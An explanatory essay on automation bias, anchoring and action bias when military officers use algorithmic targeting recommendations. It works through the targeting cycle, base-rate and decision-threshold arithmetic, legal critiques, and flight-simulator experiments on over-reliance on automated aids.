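# Automation bias, anchoring and action bias in military decisions made with algorithmic recommendations

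## How algorithmic recommendations enter targeting decisions, and the three biases

Automation bias, anchoring and action bias are tendencies of human judgment that could distort military decisions made with algorithmic recommendations. Armed forces now use software that proposes targets, forecasts civilian deaths and ranks courses of action, but a person makes the final decision. That person may rely on the software too much (automation bias), stay too close to the first figure or label on the screen (anchoring), or strike when waiting would be better (action bias). Whether and how often officers do these things is disputed, partly because the terms are used loosely.

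### What a decision-support system does

An AI decision-support system is software that analyses data and offers information or recommendations, which a person may accept or reject. Militaries have used computerised aids for decades. An older aid might calculate an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed using a formula that a programmer wrote, so the same inputs always give the same answer and a user can check it by hand. Machine-learning systems instead derive their rules from examples. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a study of military computing commissioned by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), gives the example of a system that identifies a missile by how closely an object matches the things labelled "missile" in its training data. It is often hard for the user to find out which similarities led to the match.

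Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, sort the outputs of decision support systems into description of data already collected, prediction of what will happen, and prescription of what to do. A descriptive output might read "armoured fighting vehicle". A prescriptive output in an ICRC example goes much further: it reports 85 per cent confidence that the vehicle is a threatening enemy tank and recommends long-range artillery.

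CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes forecasts based on physical laws from forecasts about people, which lack accurate models and directly observed data. A casualty estimate involves both, because it depends on the physics of the blast and on who will be at home at, for example, nine in the evening.

With a decision-support system, a person selects, authorises or vetoes the target, whereas an autonomous weapon system, by the ICRC definition that Nadibaidze and colleagues use, selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention once someone has activated it. The distinction is not always clear, because CSET's *Beyond Targeting* defines decision-support systems broadly enough to include software that acts on information. Still, when most people call these systems safer, they are thinking of the person's veto.

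Nadibaidze and colleagues point out that having a human "in the loop" does not guarantee any particular quality of human involvement. One reason, according to the ICRC, is that software can merge several analyses, each of which a person used to work on, into a single proposal, leaving the officer at the end to judge only whether to trust the system.

### The six phases of targeting

Targeting is mostly staff work, and a recommendation can enter long before anyone considers firing. US forces follow the six-phase Joint Targeting Cycle described in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), and NATO's cycle is similar. The phases overlap, and staff return to an earlier one when the situation changes.

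In phase 1 the commander issues objectives and guidance: which kinds of target matter most, what counts as adequate identification, who may approve what.

A particular person or building first becomes a candidate target in phase 2, target development. Analysts open an electronic folder and fill it with intelligence on what the candidate does for the enemy. Intelligence agencies may then vet the candidate by checking whether the folder characterises it correctly. Vetting is optional, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff reserve it for cases with a high risk of mischaracterisation or a possible civilian use, because vetting every target would strain the agencies. A board also validates candidates by checking them against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. Commanders nominate targets from the validated list, and staff rank the nominations. Software can flag the candidate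 in the first place, supply the label in the folder, or rank the nominations. If it flags many more candidates than analysts used to find, it also increases the demand for vetting, which the doctrine already treats as scarce.

Phase 3, capabilities analysis, matches weapons to targets and estimates their effects. It includes the collateral damage estimate, a forecast of the civilian harm a strike will cause. Doctrine forbids staff to decide whether to authorise a strike "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process". But if the expected harm exceeds set criteria, the decision goes up to the secretary of defense or the president, so a low estimate can keep it at a lower level.

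In phase 4 the commander approves, rejects or modifies the ranked list, and staff assign forces to it. In phase 5 units plan and carry out the mission, and must confirm the target's identity again before engaging. For targets that appear or move quickly, they use a faster routine called dynamic targeting, whose steps are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Staff estimate the time available when they fix the target's position, and update the estimate as they track it. The general standards for intelligence stay the same, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that such a target may have a less detailed folder. During dynamic targeting, software can supply a live identification, a suggested weapon and a countdown. In phase 6, combat assessment, staff examine the results and use them in the next round.

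*The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026), a legal article on proportionality, places the reported use of decision support mainly in phases 2, 3 and 5. The phase 4 decision formally remains the commander's, but much of what the commander decides on has come through the software. For this reason, Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, object to describing the systems as mere aids. They read the reports from Gaza, where Israel's Lavender and Gospel are the best-known examples, as showing that the software already has a part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets.

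### Three biases and their opposites

Automation bias means relying on an automated aid more than its reliability and the other available evidence warrant. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes the two errors it usually leads to. A commission error is acting on a wrong recommendation, and an omission error is missing something because the aid did not flag it. Both can kill civilians, for example when an analyst accepts a false "fighter" label (commission) or a planner never looks for a clinic because the map on the screen shows none (omission).

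*The ‘Need’ for Speed* (Bo and Dorsey, 2024) defines automation bias as a tendency to trust machine decisions without critically questioning them, even against contradictory information. An observer could watch for this habit, but whether it is a mistake depends on how good the machine is and how strong the contradictory information is. Someone who accepts every output of an excellent system may do better than a colleague who disputes them.

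Complacency means checking an automated aid less often than the task requires. Writers often confuse it with automation bias, and the two do occur together. Kahn and colleagues list lowered vigilance among the effects of automation bias. But an operator can be complacent for months without making an error if the system is right throughout that time.

Anchoring is adjusting too little from a value or judgment seen first, whether it comes from a machine or a colleague. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* argues that a collateral damage estimate produced in phase 3 may keep the commander's judgment close to it in phase 4, even after new information has come in. It raises the same concern about a former US practice of setting a number of expected civilian deaths above which a commander had to seek higher approval. Officers may come to treat such a number as the acceptable amount.

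Action bias is a preference for acting when waiting or doing nothing has the better expected outcome. Bo and Dorsey call it cognitive action bias and argue that it is largely why software that produces large numbers of targets makes more strikes likely. They offer this as an explanation but do not measure it, and strikes could also increase without any change in commanders' inclination to act. A commander who approves half of all target nominations will approve five out of ten and fifty out of a hundred. To detect action bias, researchers have to look at the share of nominations approved or, better, at cases where waiting was clearly the better choice.

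Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is rejecting an algorithm's advice although the evidence favours relying on it. Omission bias, the opposite of action bias, is judging harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm caused by not acting. Despite its name, it is unrelated to omission errors. A staff could easily include people with opposite biases, or one person could show both at different times in the same shift.

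### An invented strike nomination

A hypothetical case shows where each bias would affect a decision. A system combines phone records with drone video and labels a man as a fighter in an armed group. He sleeps in a house at the edge of a town.

The system's label, "fighter", comes first in the man's target folder, followed by whatever the analyst adds. She has footage from three mornings of him unloading flour at a bakery, which is consistent with his being either a baker or a fighter who also works there. Suppose the footage and what the unit knows about the system's errors justify sending the folder back for more work, but she passes it on because the system labeled him a fighter. This is automation bias, and if he is only a baker, she has made a commission error. If she never opened the footage, "complacency" is the better term. Nobody requests the optional vetting, and the board validates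 him as a target.

Next, the software forecasts four civilian deaths. That evening, a second family of four arrives at the house. A planner who sees them get out of the car raises the estimate to five, though he would have written eight if he had counted from scratch. This is anchoring on the software's forecast. The mistake in the label makes the error worse, because if the man is not a fighter, he should be counted too, and there is no military advantage to weigh against any of the deaths.

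The commander has already approved the man as what doctrine calls an on-call target, meaning that a strike is planned but its timing is open. Now the screen shows that he will probably leave within twenty minutes. The commander can strike, call off the strike, or keep the drone overhead and wait for the man to cross the open ground on his way to the bakery. A strike there would endanger fewer people, and another morning's footage might show who he is. The ICRC calls this kind of waiting "tactical patience", a recognised technique for reducing civilian casualties. If waiting has the better expected outcome and the commander strikes because he cannot bear to let the opportunity pass, he shows action bias. But limited time can also be a good reason to hurry, for instance when the man is on his way to plant a bomb.

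An officer in the same situation could also show the opposite tendencies. He shows algorithm aversion if he discards the label merely because a machine produced it, even though the rest of the folder supports it. He shows omission bias if he lets a real bomber go because deaths from his own missile weigh more with him than the same number of deaths from the bomb. But holding fire is not always a sign of bias. The law prohibits an attack whose expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and an officer who holds fire for that reason is following the law.

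Suppose the strike goes ahead, and the man was a baker. An investigator would find an approval in the record, and any of the three biases could have produced it. They could also have worked together, since trust in the label makes the strike seem more valuable, the low estimate makes it seem less harmful, and the countdown makes waiting look like a loss. It is also possible that there was no bias and a reasonable commander acted on misleading evidence. The assessment in phase 6 may not reveal the error if the assessor starts from a folder that lists the dead man as a fighter.

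Automation bias and anchoring are especially easy to confuse because the system's label is both a machine's output and the first thing the analyst sees. To tell the biases apart, a researcher has to change one feature of the case and keep the rest the same, as in the table below. Researchers can do this in a laboratory but hardly ever in a war.

| One change to the case | If automation bias is at work | If anchoring is at work | If action bias is at work |
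|---|---|---|---|
| An equally reliable human analyst supplies the label and the figure | Their pull weakens | Their pull stays | No change |
| Staff learn that "four" is an arbitrary default, unrelated to this house | The figure loses its pull | Estimates still stay near four | No change |
| The system recommends waiting | The officer waits, even against good evidence for striking | Little change while the figures stay the same | The officer still leans towards striking |
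| The man will stay for two days and watching him costs nothing | No change | No change | The officer still strikes early |

### What the human decision is for

The ICRC holds that humans must make the legal determinations in an attack, such as whether the expected civilian harm is excessive, and that they cannot transfer this responsibility to a program. Few people who write about these systems disagree. They disagree about how the software affects the person who decides. Its advocates argue that faster and wider analysis helps a commander assess the information available from all sources, as the law already requires. By contrast, Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that decision support can degrade the judgment on which compliance with the law depends, and names automation bias as one of the causes.

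Both sides count on the human decision as a safeguard against bad recommendations. An officer who approves everything stops none of them. An officer who rejects one recommendation in ten at random stops a tenth of the wrong ones and a tenth of the right ones. This looks like scrutiny in the statistics, but it does nothing to separate wrong recommendations from right ones. The safeguard's value therefore depends on whether officers reject wrong recommendations more often than right ones, and this has to be measured.

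## What theory predicts, and how much reliance is correct

The ideal is calibrated reliance, which means following advice when it is likely to be right and rejecting it when it is likely to be wrong. The right amount of reliance depends on the system's accuracy, what else the officer knows and how serious a mistake would be. Simple arithmetic with invented figures turns this ideal into a benchmark researchers can measure people against.

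### How often a flag is right

Suppose 200 of the 10,000 adults in a town are fighters. A system flags 90 per cent of the fighters and, by mistake, 5 per cent of the other adults, which makes 180 fighters and 490 others. Only 27 per cent of these 670 people are fighters. This share is the system's positive predictive value.

The system classifies about 95 per cent of the town correctly, so its manufacturer could honestly advertise it as 95 per cent accurate. An officer who hears that figure may think that a flag is 95 per cent certain, although nearly three flags in four are wrong. The reason is that the other residents outnumber the fighters by 49 to 1, so even a low error rate among them produces a lot of false flags. (A program that never flagged anyone would be 98 per cent accurate in this town.)

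Software can also show a percentage with each identification instead of a bare flag. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests that this could ideally make targeting more transparent and accurate, depending on how people use it. But a percentage that is right for one population can be badly wrong for another. If the developers tested the system on a group in which half the people were fighters, 95 per cent of its flags would be right, and the screen might show "95 per cent". In the town, the same flag would be right 27 per cent of the time.

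The flag is still useful. It raises the chance that a man is a fighter from 2 per cent to 27 per cent, because the system flags fighters 18 times as often as it flags others. An analyst who uses the flags to decide which 670 of 10,000 folders to read is relying on the system sensibly. To get from 27 to 90 per cent, she needs more evidence that is about 24 times as likely to turn up for a fighter as for anyone else. The footage of a man unloading flour at a bakery is much weaker evidence and may even suggest that he is not a fighter. If civilians are three times as likely as fighters to spend their mornings like this, the footage lowers the chance to 11 per cent. The new evidence also has to be independent of the old. A second program that reads the same phone records will probably repeat many of the first one's mistakes.

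### How far to move towards the system's figure

For numerical forecasts, researchers measure reliance by the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a planner expects a strike to kill 12 civilians, the system forecasts 4 deaths, and he revises his estimate to 6. His weight of advice is (6 − 12) / (4 − 12) = 0.75, so he moved three quarters of the way to the system's figure. The weight is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who adopts it completely.

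Whether 0.75 is too much depends on how accurate the planner and the system are. Assume that neither of them is too high or too low on average, and that their errors are independent. The most accurate way to combine the two estimates is then to give the system this weight:

planner's error variance / (planner's error variance + system's error variance)

Error variance here is the average of the squared errors. If the system's error variance is a third of the planner's, the best weight on the system's recommendation is 1 / (1 + 1/3) = 0.75, which is the weight the planner used. If the two were equally accurate, the best weight would be 0.5 and he should have settled on eight.

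If he and the system are equally accurate but he still gives the system a weight of 0.75, he is relying on it too much. His final estimates nevertheless have an error variance 37.5 per cent lower than his unaided ones, compared with 50 per cent lower at the best weight. People can therefore over-rely on a system and still do better than they would without it, so finding over-reliance in an experiment does not by itself show that the system did harm.

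The answer changes if the assumptions fail. Suppose the staff know that the system undercounts by four people on average. The planner should first correct its forecast from four to eight and then combine the estimates, which gives nine. His weight of advice, measured against the four on the screen, is now only 0.375, which is correct. Correlated errors have a less obvious effect. If the planner and the system use the same outdated population figures, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight on the system, which is the more accurate of the two, rises from 0.75 to 0.94. The planner's own estimate then adds very little, and his agreement with the system is weak evidence that the system is right.

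To calculate a weight of advice, a researcher needs the estimate the person made before seeing the advice. In a targeting cell, the software's forecast may well come first, leaving no such estimate. A planner who writes "five" after seeing "four" could be anchored, or he could have good reasons to trust the forecast.

The calculation also requires a track record for the system, and sometimes there isn't one. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph, contrasts labels with plans. When a system identifies a tank, an operator can check the label against the sensor data. But nobody can know in advance whether a recommended plan will work, and even the outcome may not show whether the advice was good, because a failed plan may have been the best one available and a successful plan may have rested on a spurious correlation. Pfaff concludes that past performance is not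 a sufficient basis for trust, and proposes assessing how well the whole arrangement of people, software and data fits the environment in which it operates. That fit is much harder to express as a number. Calibrated reliance is easiest to measure for labels, and it can also be measured for casualty forecasts if someone counts the dead afterwards.

### When the evidence justifies a strike

Let p be the probability that a target is valid, B the gain from striking a valid target and C the loss from striking a wrong one. B and C are both relative to waiting. The expected value of a strike is then pB − (1 − p)C, and striking is better than waiting only if

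p > C / (B + C)

If the loss from a wrong strike is three times the gain from a right one, p has to exceed 75 per cent. If the loss is nine times the gain, p has to exceed 90 per cent. In the town, where p is 27 per cent for a flag alone, the flag would justify a strike only if the loss from killing the wrong person were less than about 37 per cent of the gain from killing the right one.

People easily forget that the gain from striking should be measured against waiting. If a correct strike gains B = 10 over waiting and a mistaken one loses C = 30, the threshold for striking is 75 per cent. Now suppose that the man will probably still be there tomorrow, so that a commander who waits keeps eight of the ten units of gain, and that another night of surveillance would reveal a mistake. Striking tonight then gains only two units more than waiting, and the threshold rises to 94 per cent. If the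 man is about to disappear for good, B returns to ten and the threshold to 75 per cent. An officer who becomes readier to strike when a countdown appears on the screen may therefore be reasoning correctly.

Action bias can lead an officer to strike when the probability p is below the threshold, but so can overestimating p. Suppose the threshold is 75 per cent and the true probability is 27 per cent, but the screen shows 95 per cent and the officer believes it. If he strikes, he makes the wrong decision because he trusted the screen too much, and he may have no particular preference for action. To diagnose action bias, researchers need to know what the officer himself thought the probability was.

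A strike that passes the threshold may still be unlawful, because the expected civilian harm may be excessive. People will also disagree about the size of B and C, so the formula is most useful in experiments, where the researcher can fix the payoffs. In a real war, it can at most be used to find inconsistency, for example when an officer demands 90 per cent certainty in one case and accepts 60 per cent in another with the same stakes.

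### When recommendations multiply

Suppose that 10 per cent of a system's recommendations are wrong and that human reviewers catch most of these. The number of wrong recommendations that get through depends on both the volume and the quality of the review:

| Recommendations a day | Wrong ones | Share of wrong ones caught | Wrong ones approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 80% | 2 |
| 500 | 50 | 80% | 10 |
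| 500 | 50 | 40% | 30 |

If the number of recommendations rises fivefold and review stays equally good, wrong approvals rise from two to ten. If the share of errors that reviewers catch also halves, from 80 to 40 per cent, wrong approvals rise to 30, 15 times the original number. To keep wrong approvals at two, reviewers would have to catch 96 per cent of errors while checking five times as many recommendations.

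Review would plausibly get worse, because a single reviewer working eight hours has almost five minutes for each of 100 recommendations but less than one minute for each of 500. A force might avoid the result in the last row of the table by hiring more reviewers. A fall from 80 to 40 per cent would not prove that reviewers trust the machine more than they used to, since their trust may be unchanged and they may have no time to look.

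### Why people might rely too much

Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, find two rival explanations in the experimental literature. One is that people accept the system's output to save the mental effort of cross-checking it. An analyst can do this without thinking highly of the system, for example by accepting its output without opening the footage. If this explanation is right, errors should become rarer when contrary evidence is easy to see.

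The other explanation is overtrust, meaning people believe the system is more capable than it is, because of its reputation or because it has worked well for them so far. Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which most participants expected an automated aid to beat a human assistant by a wide margin. Explaining why the aid might make mistakes increased participants' trust in it, even though they knew it had made twice as many errors as they had. An analyst who overtrusts the system may watch all of the footage, conclude that the man looks like a baker and pass on the folder anyway, so making the footage easier to find would not help her.

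Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, which is failing to check a system's advice, from strong automation bias, which is following the advice after seeing evidence against it. Their evidence for the strong kind includes a trust game run by Klingbeil and colleagues. Each player saw a partner's past choices, judged whether the partner would cooperate, and decided whether to cooperate. Among players who thought the partner very unlikely to cooperate, 6 per cent cooperated without advice, compared with 44 per cent when advice labelled as coming from an AI favoured cooperation. Advice from a human expert had no significant effect. Comparing the two sources separates the influence of a machine from the influence of advice in general, but a game between strangers is very different from a decision to kill someone.

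Jovchevski and colleagues judge deference by how well trust matches the system's real capabilities, regardless of the user's confidence. This is their reply to the objection that people who abandon their own judgment are often just unsure of it, and that deferring to a better judge is rational. In their example, a loan officer thinks, without much confidence, that an applicant with an irregular income is creditworthy, but the system rates the applicant as high-risk. The officer knows that the system's training data contain too few people with this kind of income, but he defers to it because it has generally served him well. Jovchevski and colleagues say that he was biased if the decision turns out to be wrong.

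The example works because of what the officer knew about the data. The outcome of one loan shows very little, since good advice sometimes fails too. The sceptic is right that the correct amount of reliance depends on the user's accuracy as well as the system's, as the weight-of-advice calculation shows. A novice should move further towards a good forecast than an expert should. Low confidence is therefore a good reason to defer only when it reflects low accuracy rather than timidity.

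A different explanation concerns responsibility. Cummings, in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006), warns that computer systems can weaken a user's sense of moral agency and so erode accountability, especially if the user regards the interface as a legitimate authority. Cummings calls the resulting psychological distance a "moral buffer". An officer might know that a flag is right only 27 per cent of the time, but a wrong strike would trouble him less because the system proposed it. In the strike formula, C would feel smaller to him and so the threshold would feel lower. Correcting his beliefs about the system's accuracy would not change this.

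Fear of blame can lead people to defer to software even when they do not trust it. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not consider software that predicts reoffending particularly reliable but preferred to use it because it reduced the personal and professional risk of their decisions. This is a response to incentives, and Jovchevski and colleagues do not count it as automation bias. An officer who must write a long justification for each recommendation they reject, but none for those they approve, has a similar incentive to defer.

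Time pressure could make all of this worse, but its effects were mixed in an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, which Jovchevski and colleagues describe. In it, 28 pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in samples. In 67 of the 560 estimates they made with help from an AI system, the experts dropped their own assessment for a conflicting AI recommendation. This improved accuracy in 29 cases and replaced a correct assessment with a wrong one in the other 38. Time pressure did not make these harmful changes more frequent, but it did make the resulting errors larger.

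Lack of time can cause automation bias, but having no time to check a recommendation at all is a different problem. Jovchevski and colleagues hold that a person shows automation bias only if the contrary evidence was accessible, meaning that someone with the right expertise could have recognised it with a proper effort. Evidence in a database that the analyst had no time to open does not count. They apply this to reports that Israeli analysts approved some of the Lavender system's targets within seconds, and argue that if the analysts could not reasonably have checked, the resulting deaths are due to wrongful use or malicious misuse of the system, not to automation bias. On this view, whoever set the pace is to blame, and training the analysts to be more sceptical would achieve very little.

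### What is wrong with deferring to a machine

Over-reliance leads to worse decisions, but Jovchevski and colleagues think it is also wrong in itself, for reasons that differ between the two kinds of automation bias. Weak automation bias in a high-stakes job is negligence, because the operator ought to have checked and exposed other people to an avoidable risk by not doing so. Strong automation bias is harder to criticise in this way, because the operator did check. They object instead that she gives the machine's judgment more authority than her own simply because it comes from the machine.

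Jovchevski and colleagues first argue that automation bias interferes with a person's autonomy. In one of their examples, a radiologist's system classifies a lung nodule as benign. He sees that the nodule has irregular edges, knows that the patient smoked for years, and is confident that both are warning signs, but he sends the patient home anyway. His action contradicts his own beliefs, so it isn't fully self-governed. They admit that this argument covers only people who are confident in their own view. An unsure radiologist who trusts the system more than himself is acting consistently. For him they offer a weaker argument, that an autonomous person must be able to revise beliefs in the light of evidence. Someone who trusts the system just as much after watching it fail repeatedly may have lost this ability, though a single error wouldn't be enough to show that.

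They also blame institutions. If an organisation treats the system's output as the default and makes its staff justify every departure from it, the staff get less practice in judging for themselves. Eventually they may stop seeing themselves as entitled to make the decision.

Jovchevski and colleagues' moral argument matters more for targeting. It begins from the well-known objection to autonomous weapons that a machine cannot appreciate the value of a human life, so letting it decide to kill fails to respect the victim's dignity. On this view, a human has to be in the loop so that somebody considers the moral reasons for and against this particular killing. A commander who defers to the system does not do this. If asked why he approved the strike on the baker, he can only answer that the system is usually right. That is a reason to trust the system, but it has nothing to do with the baker.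 Jovchevski and colleagues even find an error caused by such deference morally more troubling than the same error by a fully autonomous weapon to which people had openly delegated the decision.

This last claim is hard to accept for the people in the house, who would presumably prefer a commander who defers to an accurate system over one who thinks carefully and gets it wrong more often. A system's track record is also evidence about the case at hand, since the base-rate calculation shows that the flag changes the probability that this man is a fighter. Jovchevski and colleagues could agree, because they say only that general reliability is not sufficient. The duty they defend would then be fairly modest. The commander may follow the system against contrary evidence, but he must have considered that evidence and be able to say why it did not change his mind. To encourage this, they suggest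 design features such as "reflection machines", which prompt users to think again.

They also make an exception that could be very large. Deference may be rational, they write, when a system reliably and significantly outperforms people at a task that people cannot verify, or cannot verify in a reasonable time. A force that produces 500 recommendations a day has itself made verification take too long, and could use that as an excuse to defer. To prevent this, the exception would have to depend on how long a check takes when there are enough staff to do it.

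### Putting numbers on proportionality

The planner who arrived at six expected deaths still doesn't know whether six is too many, because the law provides no formula for comparing civilian harm with military advantage. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, argues that decision-support systems encourage commanders to treat this comparison as a calculation. She sees the systems as the latest step in a trend towards "quantification logics", which turn complex legal and ethical judgments into numerical thresholds and statistical models. She accepts that the software can improve a commander's understanding of the situation and sometimes help protect civilians.

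In later work, Dorsey traces the trend back to the Vietnam War. The US military's Hamlet Evaluation System scored progress in the countryside using measures such as enemy presence and government control. The inputs were subjective, some people manipulated them, and the scores did not reflect actual conditions there. Dorsey considers this an example of the McNamara fallacy, the habit of ignoring whatever is hard to measure.

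She thinks something similar can happen to civilian harm. A forecast of four deaths leaves out injuries, although the law covers them, as well as families who lose their homes or a neighbourhood that loses its water supply. Existing models often omit secondary explosions too. A commander who assumes the software has accounted for everything relevant will not look for what is missing. He may also see a short list of options without learning how many others there were, which Dorsey compares to looking at the world through a straw.

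Numbers can also change the order in which people ask questions. In Dorsey's reading of the law, an attacker must first take all feasible precautions against harming civilians, and proportionality becomes relevant only for the harm that remains. A commander who sees a casualty estimate on the screen may consider whether four deaths are acceptable before anyone has worked out whether a smaller weapon or a different hour would reduce the estimate to zero. Because targeting is a cycle, the harm that commanders accept in one round can also influence the estimates in the next and gradually raise the level considered acceptable. Human Rights Watch similarly fears that standards of civilian protection will slip as states accept probabilities in place of legal assessments.

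Dorsey bases these claims on legal analysis, history and research on other kinds of work, not on measurements of what commanders do. Numbers can also help protect civilians. A forecast of forty deaths is harder to ignore than a colleague's vague unease about a crowded street. Even the US casualty thresholds that Dorsey criticises were meant to send the most dangerous strikes to a more senior officer. The disagreement is about how commanders use the figure, which an experiment could test. Researchers could describe the same strike to two groups of officers, tell both groups that it would cut off a clinic's electricity, and give only one group a death forecast. If Dorsey is right, the officers with the forecast will pay less attention to the clinic.

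### More destruction without any bias

All these accounts assume that the software changes how people judge. Shany and Shereshevsky, two legal scholars, describe a danger that does not depend on such a change. The laws of war permit attacks on enemy fighters but do not require them. A soldier who could lawfully shoot may decide not to, out of compassion, out of political interest in later reconciliation, or for no clear reason. As a result, armies usually do less damage than the law allows. Shany and Shereshevsky call the legal maximum a "ceiling" and the damage actually done a "floor", and consider the gap between them essential to making war more humane.

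In a 2025 blog post they used this idea mainly to argue against autonomous weapons, since an army could program these to attack every lawful target they find. They were less worried about decision support, because a person can still decline a recommendation, and they were not convinced that the evidence of automation bias was adequate. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that another article with Shany concluded that decision-support systems also threaten restraint. Armies left some lawful targets alone only because they lacked the capacity to find and attack them all, and software removes part of this limit.

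Shereshevsky compares a human process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year with an AI system that finds 50 in a day. At that rate, the system finds 18,250 a year. If a force strikes every target found and each strike kills one civilian, civilian deaths rise from 100 a year to 18,250. This can happen even if every label and forecast is correct, every strike is proportionate, and no commander makes a biased decision. All the attacks can be lawful because the proportionality rule applies to each attack separately and sets no limit on the total.

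Shereshevsky, whose own experiment on strike approvals found no sign of automation bias, acknowledges that this argument is theoretical. He leaves open whether armies in a bitter urban war would destroy much less without the software, or would attack as many targets as their analysts could find. A shortage of targets may also not be what limits an army's strikes. If it has enough aircraft and bombs for ten strikes a day, a list of fifty targets does not let it strike more often, although the longer list may change which places it hits.

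When a list grows from 100 names to 18,250, most of the added people probably matter less to the enemy's war effort than the first hundred did. In the strike formula, B is lower for them, so the threshold is higher, and a consistent commander should approve a smaller share of them. If the share stays the same as the list grows, the commander has become less demanding in practice, and Shereshevsky's account alone does not explain why.

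One of Shereshevsky's remedies is a legal presumption that a strike based on decision support is unlawful if the civilian harm exceeds a set level, which is the kind of fixed threshold that Dorsey criticises. Another is a rule that allows such strikes only against high-value targets. He acknowledges that someone would have to define "high-value", and that an enemy who knew the rule could protect its forces by placing more of them among civilians.

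## Laboratory simulations of cockpits and command posts

The idea of automation bias comes largely from experiments in flight simulators. By the 1990s airliners carried computers that planned routes, monitored the engines and reported faults. Psychologists working with NASA suspected that crews had stopped checking for themselves. The aids in their experiments, and in the military simulations that followed, were much simpler than today's targeting software. But in a simulator the experimenter can choose when the aid is wrong and count how often people notice.

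### A false engine fire

In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested 25 airline pilots in a simulated "glass cockpit", where computer screens replace most of the dials. During the flight, a message warned of an engine fire. The engine's readings were normal and no other signs of a fire appeared, but every pilot who got the message shut the engine down. About two thirds of them later remembered seeing at least one other sign of fire.

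Shutting down the engine may not have been a mistake. An airliner can fly on one engine, but a fire can destroy the plane. Suppose a needless shutdown does a tenth as much harm as a necessary one does good. By the formula for strikes, a pilot should then shut down the engine whenever the chance of a fire is above 9 per cent, and a message from a usually reliable system would easily raise it above that. The false memories are better evidence of bias. A pilot who had weighed the normal readings against the message would be unlikely to remember a warning that never came, so these pilots had probably assumed the other signs of fire were present instead of looking for them.

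Mosier and colleagues also made some of the pilots accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the experimenters had told them, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. This is only a correlation in a small group, and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

All of these pilots had the same automation, so the study could not show how they would have done without it.

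### What an aid adds and what it costs

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) made that comparison with 80 students, half of whom had an aid. According to *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, each student flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. The flights included 100 such events, or one every 40 seconds.

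The aid announced events and told students which button to press. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on six others. The experimenters had warned the students that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and the map were always right, so the students could have caught every error by glancing at the rest of the screen.

Skitka's averages break down as follows. The figures for wrong directives come from subtraction.

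| What the aid did | Events | Handled correctly with the aid | Handled correctly without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right directive | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Failed to announce the event | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong directive | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 2.4 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.2 for students without it. These are omission errors. They also obeyed 3.9 of the six wrong directives, which are commission errors, and only one student obeyed none. (The unaided students' perfect score on these six is no achievement, since nobody gave them a wrong directive to obey.)

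Even so, the aid raised the overall score by five points. With it, the students gave about 11 more correct responses on the ordinary events and about six fewer on the twelve where the aid failed. But the score weights all mistakes equally. If a mistake caused by the aid's failure is more than about 1.8 times as bad as an ordinary mistake, the students would have been better off without the aid. In targeting, the ratio could be far higher, for example if an ordinary mistake delays a routine report and one caused by the aid's failure kills a civilian.

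The same numbers can be used to assess how well people guard against the machine's errors. Someone who obeyed every directive and did nothing else would have handled 88 events correctly. The students handled 88.7, an improvement of less than one event in a hundred over the machine alone. They caught between five and six of its errors but failed to carry out almost as many correct directives.

The students disobeyed about 35 per cent of the wrong directives and failed to follow about 6 per cent of the right ones, and some of those failures to follow right directives were probably slips. So they did distinguish wrong directives from right ones, as a safeguard must, but they did it badly considering that they had infallible gauges in front of them.

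### Why they did not notice

On average, the students underestimated the aid, so overestimating it does not seem to explain why they failed to check it. They thought it announced about 81 per cent of events, when it announced 94 per cent, and their estimate of how often its directives were right was equally low.

Errors were more common among students who said the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map, or that it made their responses more accurate. These views correlated at 0.44 with omission errors and around 0.6 with commission errors. This fits the "moral buffer" explanation, in which relying on a machine weakens the user's sense of responsibility, but students who made many errors may also have answered the questionnaire in a way that excused them.

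Skitka writes that students who considered the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, and calls the pattern somewhat contradictory. The table of correlations seems to show the opposite, that the more often students thought the aid had failed, the fewer errors they made. That result would not be contradictory, because people who expect failures look for them.

A separate experiment tested whether people ignore contrary evidence or do not look at it. Skitka asked 70 students to imagine flying a plane after a loud bang. The computer reported a fire in engine 1, but the gauges indicated that engine 2 was failing. Each student made 18 choices about which engine to shut down, with different stated reliabilities for the computer and the gauges. Most followed whichever source was more reliable. When the two were equally reliable, the students showed no significant preference for the computer.

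Skitka concludes that people in the simulator obeyed wrong directives because they had not checked the gauges. When the contrary evidence and its reliability were in plain view, the bias disappeared on average, but many students favoured the computer in about two thirds of their choices and many others favoured the gauges equally strongly.

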